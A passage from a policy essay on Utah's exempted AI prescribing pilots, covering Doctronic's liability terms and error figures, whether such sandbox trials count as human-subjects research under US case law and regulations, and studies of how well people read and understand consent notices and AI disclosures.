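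The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for AI renewals, reasoning that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. The state's slides list updated terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements. But Jaiswal and colleagues were still criticising terms that capped damages, denied a doctor–patient relationship and required patients to bring claims individually before a private arbitrator.

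A court might refuse to enforce such terms against an injured patient, given the state's agreement. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, explained in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI prescriber has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Doctronic says it carries malpractice insurance for its AI, which should make it easier for a patient who wins damages to collect them.

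Patients could also struggle to prove that the system made a mistake. Jaiswal and colleagues pointed to the clause that frees Doctronic from the usual duty to keep patients' records and give patients access to them. The system must still log every decision so that reviewers can trace its reasoning, and a patient who suspects a mistake needs that log as much as a reviewer does. Other laws may give patients access to it, but the state had no obvious reason to lift the duty, since Doctronic already stores the information and could provide a copy at little cost.

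### What the results show

When Utah announced the pilot, a state spokesperson told Axios that Doctronic's recommendations matched those of human doctors in more than 99 per cent of cases. The figure probably comes from a study, described in Doctronic's proposal, that compared the company's AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. Their treatment plans agreed in 99.2 per cent of cases and their leading diagnoses in 81 per cent. Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors. The study also covered patients with new complaints, so it was weak evidence about refills for chronic illness.

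Fierce Healthcare reported more relevant figures from the pilot's first five months. In every 100 cases, the AI recommended about 72 renewals and referred the other 28 to doctors. The reviewing doctors, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations. They wanted more information about the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. In about two of every 100 cases, neither doctor would have approved the renewal on the information collected.

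The agreement rate rose from 91 per cent to 97 per cent because the higher figure counts a renewal as correct if either of two doctors accepted it. Asking for a second opinion is sensible, since doctors also disagree with each other. But only the cases that counted against the AI appear to have received one, so the second review could raise the AI's score but not lower it. A fairer test would also send a sample of approved renewals to a second doctor.

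The doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in about nine of the 28 cases it referred to them. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save some patients a delay, but the AI could also approve more renewals that should have gone to a doctor. The signed protocol does not require the count of reviewed patients to restart after such a change, even though the earlier reviews would have tested a more cautious system.

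Later figures come from an investigation by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER, published on 22 October and summarised by Nonalgorithmic. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern.

That summary does not give the number of renewals reviewed, so the error rate is uncertain. If the doctors reviewed all of the nearly 600 renewals that the AI completed, they flagged a little over 2 per cent. If they reviewed fewer, the rate was higher. The founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the service in its first year. At 2 per cent, 20,000 renewals would include about 400 that two doctors considered unsafe. Most of these would probably injure nobody, but in Phase Two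 patients could be taking the tablets before a doctor objected.

Doctronic reports no adverse events, though how much that means depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked for them. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures on the state's behalf.

The evidence of benefit is even weaker. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the Utah Department of Commerce anticipated better care and lower costs. About three months after the launch, the AI office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It had heard anecdotes about help in several languages and at any hour. It was right to put safety first, but the best argument for the pilot is that some people would otherwise go without their medicine, and the state could have asked every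 user from the start whether they had a doctor and how long they would have had to wait.

### Utah's other health pilots

Utah has expanded the programme without waiting for those answers. In April 2026 it allowed Legion Health's chatbot to renew professionals' existing prescriptions for a limited set of psychiatric medicines, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). The test lasts 12 months, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

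Three more pilots followed in October. One covers prescription refills, another care plans for pelvic floor therapy, and the third lets an AI system issue initial prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla Health, which runs the acne pilot, charges from $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. Vaidya (2026) wrote in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the new pilots could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review.

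Patients in the acne pilot need a fuller explanation than patients in Doctronic's. Someone renewing apixaban can assume that a professional once examined them and chose the drug. A patient who asks an AI system about acne may never have been examined, and what looks like acne may be something else. Some acne medicines can also harm a fetus. Because the patient relies on the software for the diagnosis, the choice of treatment and the warnings, general consent to "AI prescribing" is not enough.

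The state seems to have learned about evaluation from Doctronic's case, in which the independent review came after the company had published its own results. It launched the October pilots with outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

### What each position would have changed

Supporters of full informed consent would have required an ethics board to approve the Doctronic pilot before anyone used it. A competent board would probably have asked about missing blood tests and the lack of a minimum agreement rate, and it would have rejected a consent form that excluded liability for malpractice. Patients would have been told the risks and alternatives, and Doctronic would have had to ask for their consent again before Phase Two. The board could hardly have waived consent as impracticable, because the website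 already collects an acknowledgement from every patient.

This would have taken time, and a longer form might have put some patients off. The extra protection would also have been modest in Phase One, when a doctor checked each renewal. The case for full consent is much stronger in Phase Two.

People who favour notice and a free choice could have achieved a good deal with one more screen. For a patient renewing a blood thinner in Phase Two, it might read:

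> Software will decide whether to renew your medicine. A doctor will check the decision only afterwards. Utah normally lets only licensed professionals make this decision, but it has lifted that rule for a trial. The software may not see your recent blood tests. If you have had black stools, unusual bruising or stomach pain, speak to a doctor first. You can do that now for free.

The free consultation is essential to this position. In its proposal, Doctronic priced a video visit at $39, almost ten times the cost of an AI renewal, and a patient who is short of money might accept the software for that reason alone. A free appointment, like the one the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed in its May memo, would remove that pressure.

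Public approval is mainly meant to protect people who can't be asked for consent, and Doctronic can ask all of its patients. Still, supporters of public approval would have had the state show the proposal to the medical board before the launch, perhaps at a public meeting, and publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting the board's advice. Utah might well have approved the same pilot, but the argument about blood thinners and laboratory tests would have taken place before patients could order the drugs, instead of four months later.

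Those who think ordinary law is enough would not have changed Doctronic's notice. They should have been the most troubled by its terms of service, because their position depends on injured patients being able to sue. For lawsuits to protect patients, the state would have had to remove the malpractice disclaimer and the damages cap before the launch, and keep the duty to give patients their records. Otherwise a man who was hospitalised with a bleeding ulcer after a careless renewal might prove his case and still recover only $200.

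## Is an exempted trial research, or a service sold under lighter rules?

Utah's prescription pilot would have needed an ethics board's approval only if it counted as research on people and the law required Doctronic to follow the research rules. A trial can meet the legal definition of research even when its operator doesn't have to follow the rules that protect research subjects.

### The definition, clause by clause

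The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", which can include testing and evaluation. Under the current wording, quoted in the art college MICA's *Institutional Review Board*, work that meets this definition is research even if it belongs to a programme with another purpose. Some demonstration and service programmes, for example, may include research. A state therefore can't settle whether a trial is research by calling it "regulatory mitigation".

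A company that puts a chatbot online and waits for complaints is hardly conducting a *systematic investigation*. Utah's clinical pilots are much closer to one because they follow written protocols, each agreement specifies what the company must measure, and officials check the main figures.

Purpose matters because the definition uses the word *designed*, and the parties have different purposes. Doctronic wants to sell prescription renewals, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wants evidence. The definition doesn't specify whose purpose counts. But the company could not lawfully run the trial without the state's agreement, so the state's main reason for agreeing is hard to treat as incidental.

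*Generalizable knowledge* is knowledge that applies beyond the case studied. A clinic that measures its own error rate to fix its software is usually doing quality control. Utah's office wants to learn "whether a rule should be updated and what the updated version should say", and it reports its findings to the legislature every year. A new rule would apply to every company, so a trial would be poor evidence for changing the law if it showed only how one product performs, as an operator might argue.

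The rules also require a *human subject*. *Human Subjects Research (HSR)*, a University of North Carolina glossary entry, describes this as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, and then uses or studies that information. A patient who answers the system's questions fits this description if reviewers later study the answers.

The Belmont Report defines practice as what a professional does solely to help a particular person, with a reasonable expectation of success. Research tests a hypothesis, usually under a formal protocol. A surgeon who improvises during an operation is not doing research just because the technique is new. By this standard, a trial in which an AI renews prescriptions may be both, because renewing a prescription looks like practice and comparing the AI's decisions with doctors' looks like research.

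The Belmont Report states that a mixed activity should be reviewed if any part of it is research. An operator might still try to split the trial by sending its data analysis to an ethics board and treating the AI's decisions as an ordinary service. An American court rejected a similar split in 1976.

### *Crane v. Mathews*

In 1975 Georgia proposed to charge some patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, $2 towards most visits to a doctor and up to $25 towards a hospital stay. The project was meant to find out whether the charges would reduce "marginally needed" care. Federal law forbade such charges for basic services, but section 1115 of the Social Security Act let the secretary of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) waive the prohibition for an "experimental, pilot, or demonstration project". HEW approved the project, and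 patients sued.

*Crane v. Mathews* (Moye, 1976) upheld the waiver but rejected the way Georgia and HEW had handled the department's rules on human subjects. Georgia had certified that the project involved no human subjects. HEW accepted this for the charges but sent the accompanying surveys to an ethics board because the questions might make patients feel ashamed or embarrassed. Judge Moye wrote that protecting people from the surveys but not from the charges "defies logic". An HEW official had defined a human subject as someone "who is deliberately and personally imposed upon", and patients who had to pay for care that the law otherwise made free met that definition.

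Judge Moye left it to the ethics board to decide whether the charges put patients at risk and whether Georgia needed their consent. He gave the state 45 days to obtain the board's review and act on any recommendations, and his injunction would stop the project only if the state failed to do so. HEW objected that a consent requirement would make it impossible to test cuts in benefits. Moye answered that the rules required consent only from people at risk, who were the people the rules were meant to protect, and that the state could offer incentives to join.

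The case is a useful precedent for exempted AI trials because Georgia was also testing on people a practice that the law normally prohibited. The match is imperfect because Georgia imposed the charges on patients, whereas Doctronic's users choose the service. That difference matters less under the current definition, which requires only interaction, but it would help an operator argue that nobody had been "imposed upon".

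### How regulators exempted public benefit experiments

Two weeks after the judgment, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) responded with its *Secretary's Interpretation of "Subject at Risk"* (1976), which declared that the rules had never been meant to protect people from the effects of social or economic experiments. The secretary reasoned that charging for medical care did not put anyone at risk, because other Americans paid for care in their daily lives. This is unconvincing, because a payment that the average American hardly notices may make someone on welfare choose between a doctor and food.

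The department's successor, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), went further. Its *Waiver of Requirements as Applied to Medicaid Demonstration Projects Involving Cost-Sharing* (1982) immediately suspended the research rules for trials of Medicaid charges. HHS called ethics board review "inappropriate and unnecessary" because the secretary already had to judge whether each project would promote Medicaid's objectives. Later that month, HHS (1982) proposed a general exemption for studies of public benefit and service programmes, and HHS (1983) adopted one. The adopted exemption still required written consent if the secretary found that a study without ethics board review endangered participants.

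The current version, 45 CFR 46.104(d)(5), covers research and demonstration projects that a federal agency conducts or supports, or that federal agency heads otherwise have to approve. The projects must aim to study, evaluate, improve or otherwise examine public benefit or service programmes. The 2018 revision of the Common Rule added the word "improve", according to *Exempt Category 5*, a guide from East Tennessee State University. The responsible agency must also list each project publicly before it begins.

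Ethics boards can waive consent for public benefit studies, but they still review those studies. The exemption instead removes a study from most of the Common Rule, including the requirement for board review.

Few state AI sandboxes could use the exemption. OPRR's *Exemption for Research and Demonstration Projects on Public Benefit and Service Programs*, guidance from the office that then oversaw the rules, requires the programme under study to deliver a public benefit or service, such as medical benefits or nutrition services. A state official's approval is not enough, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 46.102 Definitions* (2014) defines an agency head as a federal officer. A federal department's test of a food assistance adviser might qualify, but a trial of a commercial legal chatbot under a state waiver would not.

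### *Beno v. Shalala* and the duty to weigh the danger

The exemption is based on the assumption that officials will consider the same risks an ethics board would have. A court examined what this involves after California cut welfare payments to about 826,000 families in 1992 to encourage recipients to work. The state exempted 5,000 families as a control group and planned to compare them with 10,000 whose payments were cut, but it had no plan to study most of the others. It also cut payments to families headed by people too disabled to work.

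In *Beno v. Shalala* (Goodwin, 1994), a divided appeals court set aside the federal waiver. Recipients had submitted extensive evidence of likely harm, and the majority found "a rather stunning lack of evidence" that the secretary had considered it. A dissenting judge thought the majority should have presumed that the secretary had read the material in front of her.

HHS defended its exemption from ethics board review by saying that such a review would duplicate the secretary's own. If so, Goodwin reasoned, the secretary had to make some finding that the project did not impose unnecessary risks. He also wrote that a cut that only saved money, with no research or experimental goal, could not qualify for a waiver. He did not order a board review or decide whether recipients had to consent.

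*Beno* is a less reliable guide to *Crane*. A footnote in *Beno* cites *Crane* to support the claim that a $2 charge irreparably injures people living at subsistence level. But in *Crane*, Moye found the evidence of such injury too speculative and refused a preliminary injunction.

The consent question that *Beno* left open arose again after Arizona raised Medicaid charges for some poor adults in 2003 and let providers turn away patients who couldn't pay. Patients challenged the changes under a federal law that bars HHS from funding experimental programmes that the secretary or a court finds dangerous to participants, unless each participant has given written, informed consent. In *Newton-Nations v. Betlach*, Paez (2011) rejected the claim, deferring to HHS's exemption and warning that public benefit programmes would be paralysed if every cut for vulnerable people broke the consent law. The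 Supreme Court ended that form of deference to agencies in 2024 but left earlier decisions in place.

In the same opinion, Paez found the secretary's approval unlawful because nothing showed that she had judged the project to have any research value. Arizona had been trying to save money, and the secretary had approved its charges under an exemption written for research and demonstration projects even though nobody had shown that they would demonstrate anything. The patients won a new review of the project but no right to refuse to take part.

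Congress has set a better standard for some Medicaid experiments. Under a provision that Paez quotes, a trial of charges above the normal limits must test a previously untried use of them, last no more than two years and use a sound method with control groups. The expected benefits to patients must be equivalent to the risks. Participation must be voluntary, or the project must accept liability for preventable damage to the health of people who had no choice. The provision did not protect the Arizona patients, because the court accepted that they fell outside the state's ordinary Medicaid plan. But its last condition would suit exempted AI trials well, because an operator that can't let people refuse should at least have to pay for the harm it could have prevented.

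### Who has to follow the research rules

Even if a court accepted that an exempted trial was research, the operator would have to follow the research rules only if a law or its own promise required it to. Usually the requirement comes with federal money. Moye stressed that the rules in *Crane* applied only to projects that HEW supported, and the Common Rule still covers only research that federal agencies conduct or support. A federal grant for a trial would bring a company under the Common Rule, but private investment or a state's permission would not.

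Many universities also choose to apply the same ethical standards to all their research on people, whoever pays for it, so a company that works with a university hospital may need approval from the hospital's ethics board. But this protection depends on how the partners divide the work. Cornell's board did not review the Facebook emotion experiment because Facebook had run it independently.

The FDA's research rules can apply to companies that receive no public money. According to a guide from Marshall University, the agency has its own definition of research, which covers experiments that involve people and a "test article", meaning a product the FDA regulates. The definition has further conditions but doesn't mention generalizable knowledge. For medical AI, these are the federal rules most likely to bind a private company, if the software is a medical device and the FDA chooses to enforce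 them.

Some states regulate research that the federal rules don't cover. Since 2002, Maryland has required all research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, regardless of who funds it. The state's attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation. New York and Virginia also regulate some privately funded research. The law professor James Grimmelmann argued in 2014 that Facebook's and OkCupid's experiments had broken Maryland's law, but no court appears to have decided the question.

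Maryland's law adopts the Common Rule's definitions and exceptions along with its duties, so an ethics board can still waive consent for a minimal-risk study. A company could also argue that the law doesn't cover its trial because the trial is a service, not research. But if the trial is research, private funding alone doesn't exempt it from review.

Suppose the AI adviser for tenants facing eviction is funded by private investors, involves no university and isn't a medical device, and the state running the sandbox has no research law of its own. The company could assign tenants at random to two versions, compare how many lose their homes and send the results to the legislature. This would be research by almost any definition, yet neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's rules would require an ethics board or informed consent. If the company ran the same experiment in Baltimore, with the same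 risk to tenants, Maryland's law would require it to follow the federal rules.

### Whether an exemption could suspend the research rules

The research rules are themselves regulations, so a broad enough sandbox might be able to suspend them. The SANDBOX Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would allow waivers of any "rule" as an existing statute defines the term, which Kraus takes to mean almost any federal agency regulation. Neither mentions the research rules, but on a plain reading of the bill, the Common Rule and the FDA's regulations on consent, ethics boards and investigational devices all appear to qualify. A court might read the bill more narrowly.

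A waiver of the Common Rule would change nothing for many private companies, because the rule doesn't apply to them. It would matter to, for example, a company using a federal grant to test an AI tutor. A waiver of the FDA's rules could affect more companies, including those that make diagnostic software.

Some consent requirements are in statutes, which the bill could not waive. The Arizona patients' provision would still apply to dangerous experiments that HHS funds. The federal law on medical devices also requires informed consent in studies of unapproved devices, with exceptions. But a statute often states a duty briefly and leaves the details to regulations. If those regulations were waived for one company, it might still have to obtain consent but no longer have to follow the list of what it must explain.

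Agency heads can already waive the Common Rule. According to *Secretarial Waivers*, a page from the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), they must now publish a justification explaining how the waiver is consistent with the Belmont principles, and any alternative procedures must be consistent with them too. OHRP lists notices on only three subjects since 1982: Medicaid charges, emergency research and epidemiological studies of prisoners.

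The SANDBOX Act has no comparable condition, and the agency would not have to consider whether people had agreed to bear the risks. *Beno* would offer little help if an application were approved because the agency had missed its deadline, since the court in *Beno* relied on a statute that required the secretary to judge each project. A sandbox law should therefore bar officials from waiving the research rules, or at least require the same public justification as the Common Rule does.

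### Whether the label should matter

Some philosophers would base an operator's duties on how little is known about a technology's effects, rather than on whether its trial is research. In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as an experiment on a social scale, because engineers can't foresee everything their products will do once people use them. Ibo van de Poel developed this idea in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), which calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to assess its risks and benefits reliably. By that standard, a new AI legal adviser is experimental whether the company calls it a trial, a beta or a finished product, and it becomes less experimental as people learn how it behaves.

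Van de Poel proposes 16 conditions for introducing such a technology responsibly. An operator should first use any other reasonable way of learning about the dangers. It should then contain the risks, expand gradually, monitor the results and be willing to stop. The people affected should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. Harm should be reversible or, failing that, the people harmed should receive compensation. Like Steel, he would not give each affected person a veto.

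This approach is attractive because it would give the tenant the same protection in every state, whoever funded the adviser. It would also prevent a company from escaping its duties by collecting no data, which answers the complaint that consent rules for experiments discourage testing.

Martin Peterson's *What Is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017) rejects three possible reasons for making the comparison. If every new product is an experiment, the word no longer distinguishes a careful study from an ordinary launch. Van de Poel can answer that the duties depend on uncertainty and not on the word, but then the comparison with experiments adds little to his argument.

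One reason to keep the old distinction is the conflict of interest that comes from wanting data. An ordinary seller may be just as uncertain about a product without having that conflict, though it has a commercial motive to keep selling.

In practice, it is hard to decide when the duties begin and end. A company needs to know before it launches whether it must seek approval, and "little experience" is too vague for it to work this out. For example, it is unclear whether an AI adviser that has helped 10,000 tenants in one state is still experimental in another state with different eviction law. Regulators could decide case by case, but a small company might wait months for a decision.

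Lawmakers could attach duties to the exemption itself, without first deciding whether the trial is research. The exemption is a clearer starting point because it has a date and specifies the operator and the protection that people are losing. The EU similarly requires consent for real-world tests of high-risk AI, whatever their scientific purpose. The duties could vary with the risk, so that a parking chatbot needed only a short notice while an AI prescriber needed an independent review and informed consent. This would not cover untested products that break no existing rule, such as Koko's AI-assisted messages. But a company that asked the state for permission to run an experiment could not then tell the people in it that they were only customers.

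## Do people read, understand and act on what they are told?

Laws that require notice or consent rely on information changing what people do. If users click through notices without reading them, a more careful explanation won't protect them any better. Experiments with website terms, medical consent forms and warnings about AI suggest that most people agree without reading much, although the wording and position of a notice can affect how much they take in.

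### How much people read

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. The sign-up page let them accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74 per cent did. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it would have taken about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. One clause in the terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and another let NameDrop share their data with employers and the National Security Agency. Of the students, 93 per cent agreed to the terms, and 98 per cent missed these clauses.

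Older people did not do much better. *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over. This time 78 per cent skipped the privacy policy, and 83 per cent accepted terms that entitled the company to a kidney or another "redundant organ".

These participants had little to lose, because they thought they were only helping to evaluate a new website. Someone renewing a prescription for a blood thinner has more reason to read. The policies were also thousands of words long, and Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an earlier experiment in which a shorter text did better when it was displayed on the screen. Almost 80 per cent of people who saw only a link to the 451-word statement ticked the box without opening it. Those who were shown the full statement spent close to a minute on it, about half the time an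 average adult would need to read it all.

Where a notice appears therefore strongly affects whether people see it. The SANDBOX Act would let a company put its warnings on a website without showing them in the product. In another study that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite, fewer than 0.2 per cent of more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' websites opened the terms of service. If users of an exempted AI product behaved the same way, fewer than one in 500 would see the warnings.

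### What participants in medical trials understand

Medical researchers usually take more trouble over consent than websites do, and their participants understand more. In *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015) combined 103 studies of people who had joined trials or enrolled their children, and found that understanding had not improved in 30 years. About 76 per cent knew that they could withdraw at any time, and 67 per cent understood the risks and side effects. Only 55 per cent could name at least one risk, and 52 per cent understood randomisation, the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment.

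Some of the studies questioned people months or years after they had agreed, so the figures partly measure memory. That still matters, because a patient in a long trial may need to remember a warning to recognise a side effect many months after signing the form. A later review, *The reality of informed consent*, concluded that only a small minority of patients clearly understood every part of what they had agreed to.

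Many participants also make the more basic mistake of taking a trial for ordinary care designed around their own needs, which is known as the *therapeutic misconception*. Appelbaum and colleagues named it in 1982 after interviewing psychiatric patients. Tam and colleagues found that 62 per cent of participants were free of it, so more than a third were not. That proportion is uncertain because researchers had not settled on a consistent definition, as Henderson, Churchill and colleagues pointed out in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (2007).

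*Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* describes patients who had heard that chance would decide their treatment but still asked staff, "Which treatment are you going to pick for me?" One patient knew that a computer would make a random selection, but expected it to choose based on the patient's symptoms. This mistake would be even easier to make in a trial that randomly assigned people to two versions of an AI adviser, because the software does tailor its answers to each user.

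People can also understand that they are in a trial and still misjudge the odds. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* calls this *therapeutic misestimation* and gives the example of a violinist who underestimates the chance that a drug will damage the nerves in their fingertips. Users of exempted AI services seem especially likely to make this error because they receive a real prescription or real advice, and so may assume that somebody has already checked how often the system is wrong.

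### What improves understanding

Better writing helps. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) asked 334 American adults to imagine joining a trial of a drug to prevent strokes. Some read the 21-page form the drug company had used in its actual trial. Others read a 14-page version in plainer language with tables and timelines, or a three-page version based on an FDA template. All of them then answered 14 questions without looking back at the form.

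| | 21-page form | 14-page form | 3-page form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Correctly named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Answered correctly about randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |

The three-page form had a fifth of the original's words and did about as well, but the 14-page form did better than either, so operators can cut too much. The experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of style, because the researchers changed both.

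More than 90 per cent of participants felt well informed, whichever form they read, but the average score was only 71 per cent. Operators should therefore not rely on users to say whether they have understood.

A quiz is a better check. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) showed 293 parents the privacy policy of a children's learning app in one of six designs, then asked six questions about it. With plain text, the median parent spent 10 seconds on the policy, and 17 per cent answered at least five questions correctly. When illustrated slides repeated the main points, 42 per cent did. After the researchers allowed for the number of designs they were comparing, that difference could still have been due to chance.

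In three of the designs, parents could consent whatever their score, and 97 per cent agreed whether they had passed or failed. Perhaps most would have accepted these terms anyway, but agreement is poor evidence that people understood a document if those who don't understand it agree just as often.

In the other designs, parents who failed had to review the material and try again, and could not consent if they failed twice. Two-thirds of those who retook the quiz improved their scores, yet only 67 of the 151 parents in these groups passed on either attempt. A prescription service with the same rule might turn away more than half its patients, some of whom would then go without their medicine. It would be better to use wrong answers to decide what to explain again, and to send patients who are still confused to a doctor.

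AI systems could do some of this explaining. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of AI in consent to medical procedures. In the few randomised trials, patients who had help from AI understood the risks better than those who went through the consent process with a doctor. In a trial of counselling before vasectomies, consultations with AI help also took about eight minutes instead of 11. However, most of the studies assessed the text AI systems produced, not what patients learned from it.

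Simpler text can also leave out too much. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* describes a Korean study in which AI editing made information about liver surgery easier to read, but reviewers rated the edited text's descriptions of the risks lower. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study of cancer trials in which more than 80 per cent of participants said that GPT-4's summaries of consent forms improved their understanding, but the model made errors when it went beyond the original text.

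Current models are much better than GPT-4 and would probably make fewer such errors. But a company that uses its AI to explain its own trial still has a reason to make the trial sound safe. An ethics board or regulator could reduce that problem by deciding which facts the AI must explain and checking a sample of the conversations.

### How people respond to learning that AI is involved

Companies may worry that an honest notice will drive users away. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI for their work were trusted less. The drops in trust included 16, 18 and 20 per cent, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI, so hiding it is risky too.

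*The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) found a similar trade-off with public health messages. The 1,500 participants retained 17 per cent less information if they knew from the start that AI had written a message. If they found out afterwards, they trusted the source much less.

The negative effect of disclosure is sometimes small, and disclosure can even have a positive effect. *How to Disclose?* (2026) cites research on short videos in which disclosure made viewers more willing to engage, particularly if they thought the AI was capable. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee about replies to medical messages. When told a computer had written the reply, 78 per cent were satisfied, compared with 82 per cent when told a human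 had. The survey sometimes named the wrong author, and participants preferred the AI-written replies whichever author it named.

The committee members' favourite disclosure was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". That wording is comforting, but it doesn't mention AI and attributes the message mainly to the doctor. A regulator that chose the most popular notice might therefore choose the least informative one.

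Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested warnings about specific risks. Some of their 500 participants saw only the usual line at the bottom of a chatbot's screen, "AI can make mistakes". Others first read cards, each describing a risk and showing an example of a bad answer. Both groups viewed the same five health conversations. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the usual line and 2.73 after the cards. Trust was lower still when the cards covered risks specific to health, but explaining why AI makes such errors had no clear additional effect.

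Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about when to use AI. Participants who knew more about AI gained some confidence, while those who didn't enjoy thinking hard lost some. The cards made people less inclined to prefer AI to a search engine for medical questions, but had no such effect for emotional companionship. The operator of a companionship chatbot should therefore not count on a warning to keep vulnerable users away.

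A fall in trust protects people only if it leads them to act sensibly. A patient who learns that an AI prescriber makes mistakes might ask a doctor to check its decision, or might give up on the refill. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers that found frightening messages worked better when they also told people how to respond.

None of these experiments tested a notice saying that a product was on trial or that the state had suspended a rule. Such a notice might lower trust more than a general warning, because it gives people a specific reason for caution. Or it might reassure them, if they took the state's involvement as approval. Regulators should test these notices before they settle on standard wording.

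### What patients want to know

Most people say they want to be notified. *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Platt, Nong and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,021 American adults in 2023. About 63 per cent said it was "very true" that it was important for them to be notified when AI was used in their care, and fewer than 5 per cent said it was not at all true. Patients in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* cared about AI that helped to diagnose or monitor them but were less concerned about AI that scheduled appointments.

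According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Michelle Mello and her colleagues at Stanford doubt that patients should be told about every AI tool, because that could overwhelm them and erode trust. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) explains that the legal test of informed consent is whether information would matter to a reasonable patient's decision. Mello's team was writing about tools that a human oversees. The case for telling patients is much stronger in an exempted trial where software makes the decision itself.

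In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a bioinformatician asks whether surgeons should also need permission for the type of suture they use. This is a fair objection to a rule covering every tool in a hospital, but it has little force against a notice about an exempted trial, because choosing a suture doesn't require the state to suspend a law.

### Refusals, skewed results and ignored warnings

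Better information can make recruitment harder. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* cites a review of 14 studies in which people tended to consent less often when they had more information and more time to think. They were also more aware that they were joining research, that they could leave and that other treatments existed, so some of those refusals are a sign that the consent process is working.

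Refusals can distort a trial's results. Suppose 1,000 patients need a prescription refill, and the AI makes a mistake in 1 per cent of the 800 simple cases and 10 per cent of the 200 complicated ones. A trial that included everyone would find 28 mistakes, a rate of 2.8 per cent. If half of the patients with complicated cases refused to take part, the trial would find 18 mistakes among 900 patients, a rate of 2 per cent, and the system would look safer than it is.

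The operator can limit this distortion by reporting mistakes separately for simple and complicated cases. The distortion matters less if patients will get the same notice and choice after the trial, because many of those who refused during the trial would not use the service afterwards either. It matters more if the company plans to drop the notice once the state changes the law, because cautious patients with complicated cases would then start using a system that few people like them had tested.

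Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) noted in *Reducing therapeutic misconception* that researchers have worried that correcting the misconception might impede recruitment. If a trial could recruit enough people only by leaving them mistaken, that would be a reason to redesign it.

Too many notices are also a problem. American patients often have to accept pages of terms about billing, benefits and security before anyone discusses their treatment, and they rarely read them, according to Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*. A trial notice added to those pages would probably go unread too. Users may also start dismissing a warning that reappears at every visit. Operators should therefore interrupt users before the first use and again when something important changes, such as when doctors stop checking prescriptions in advance.

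### Whether consent is pointless if few people read

In the NameDrop study, 7 per cent of the students, or about 38 people, refused the terms of service, so asking for consent was not a mere formality. Those who refused had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who accepted. The extra reading may not have caused the refusals, because suspicious people may read more closely, but a consent rule gave those who refused the chance to act on what they had read.

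A few careful readers can also help everyone else. Probably very few of Doctronic's patients studied its terms of service, but state officials did, found the malpractice disclaimer and proposed deleting it. They could do this only because the terms were public.

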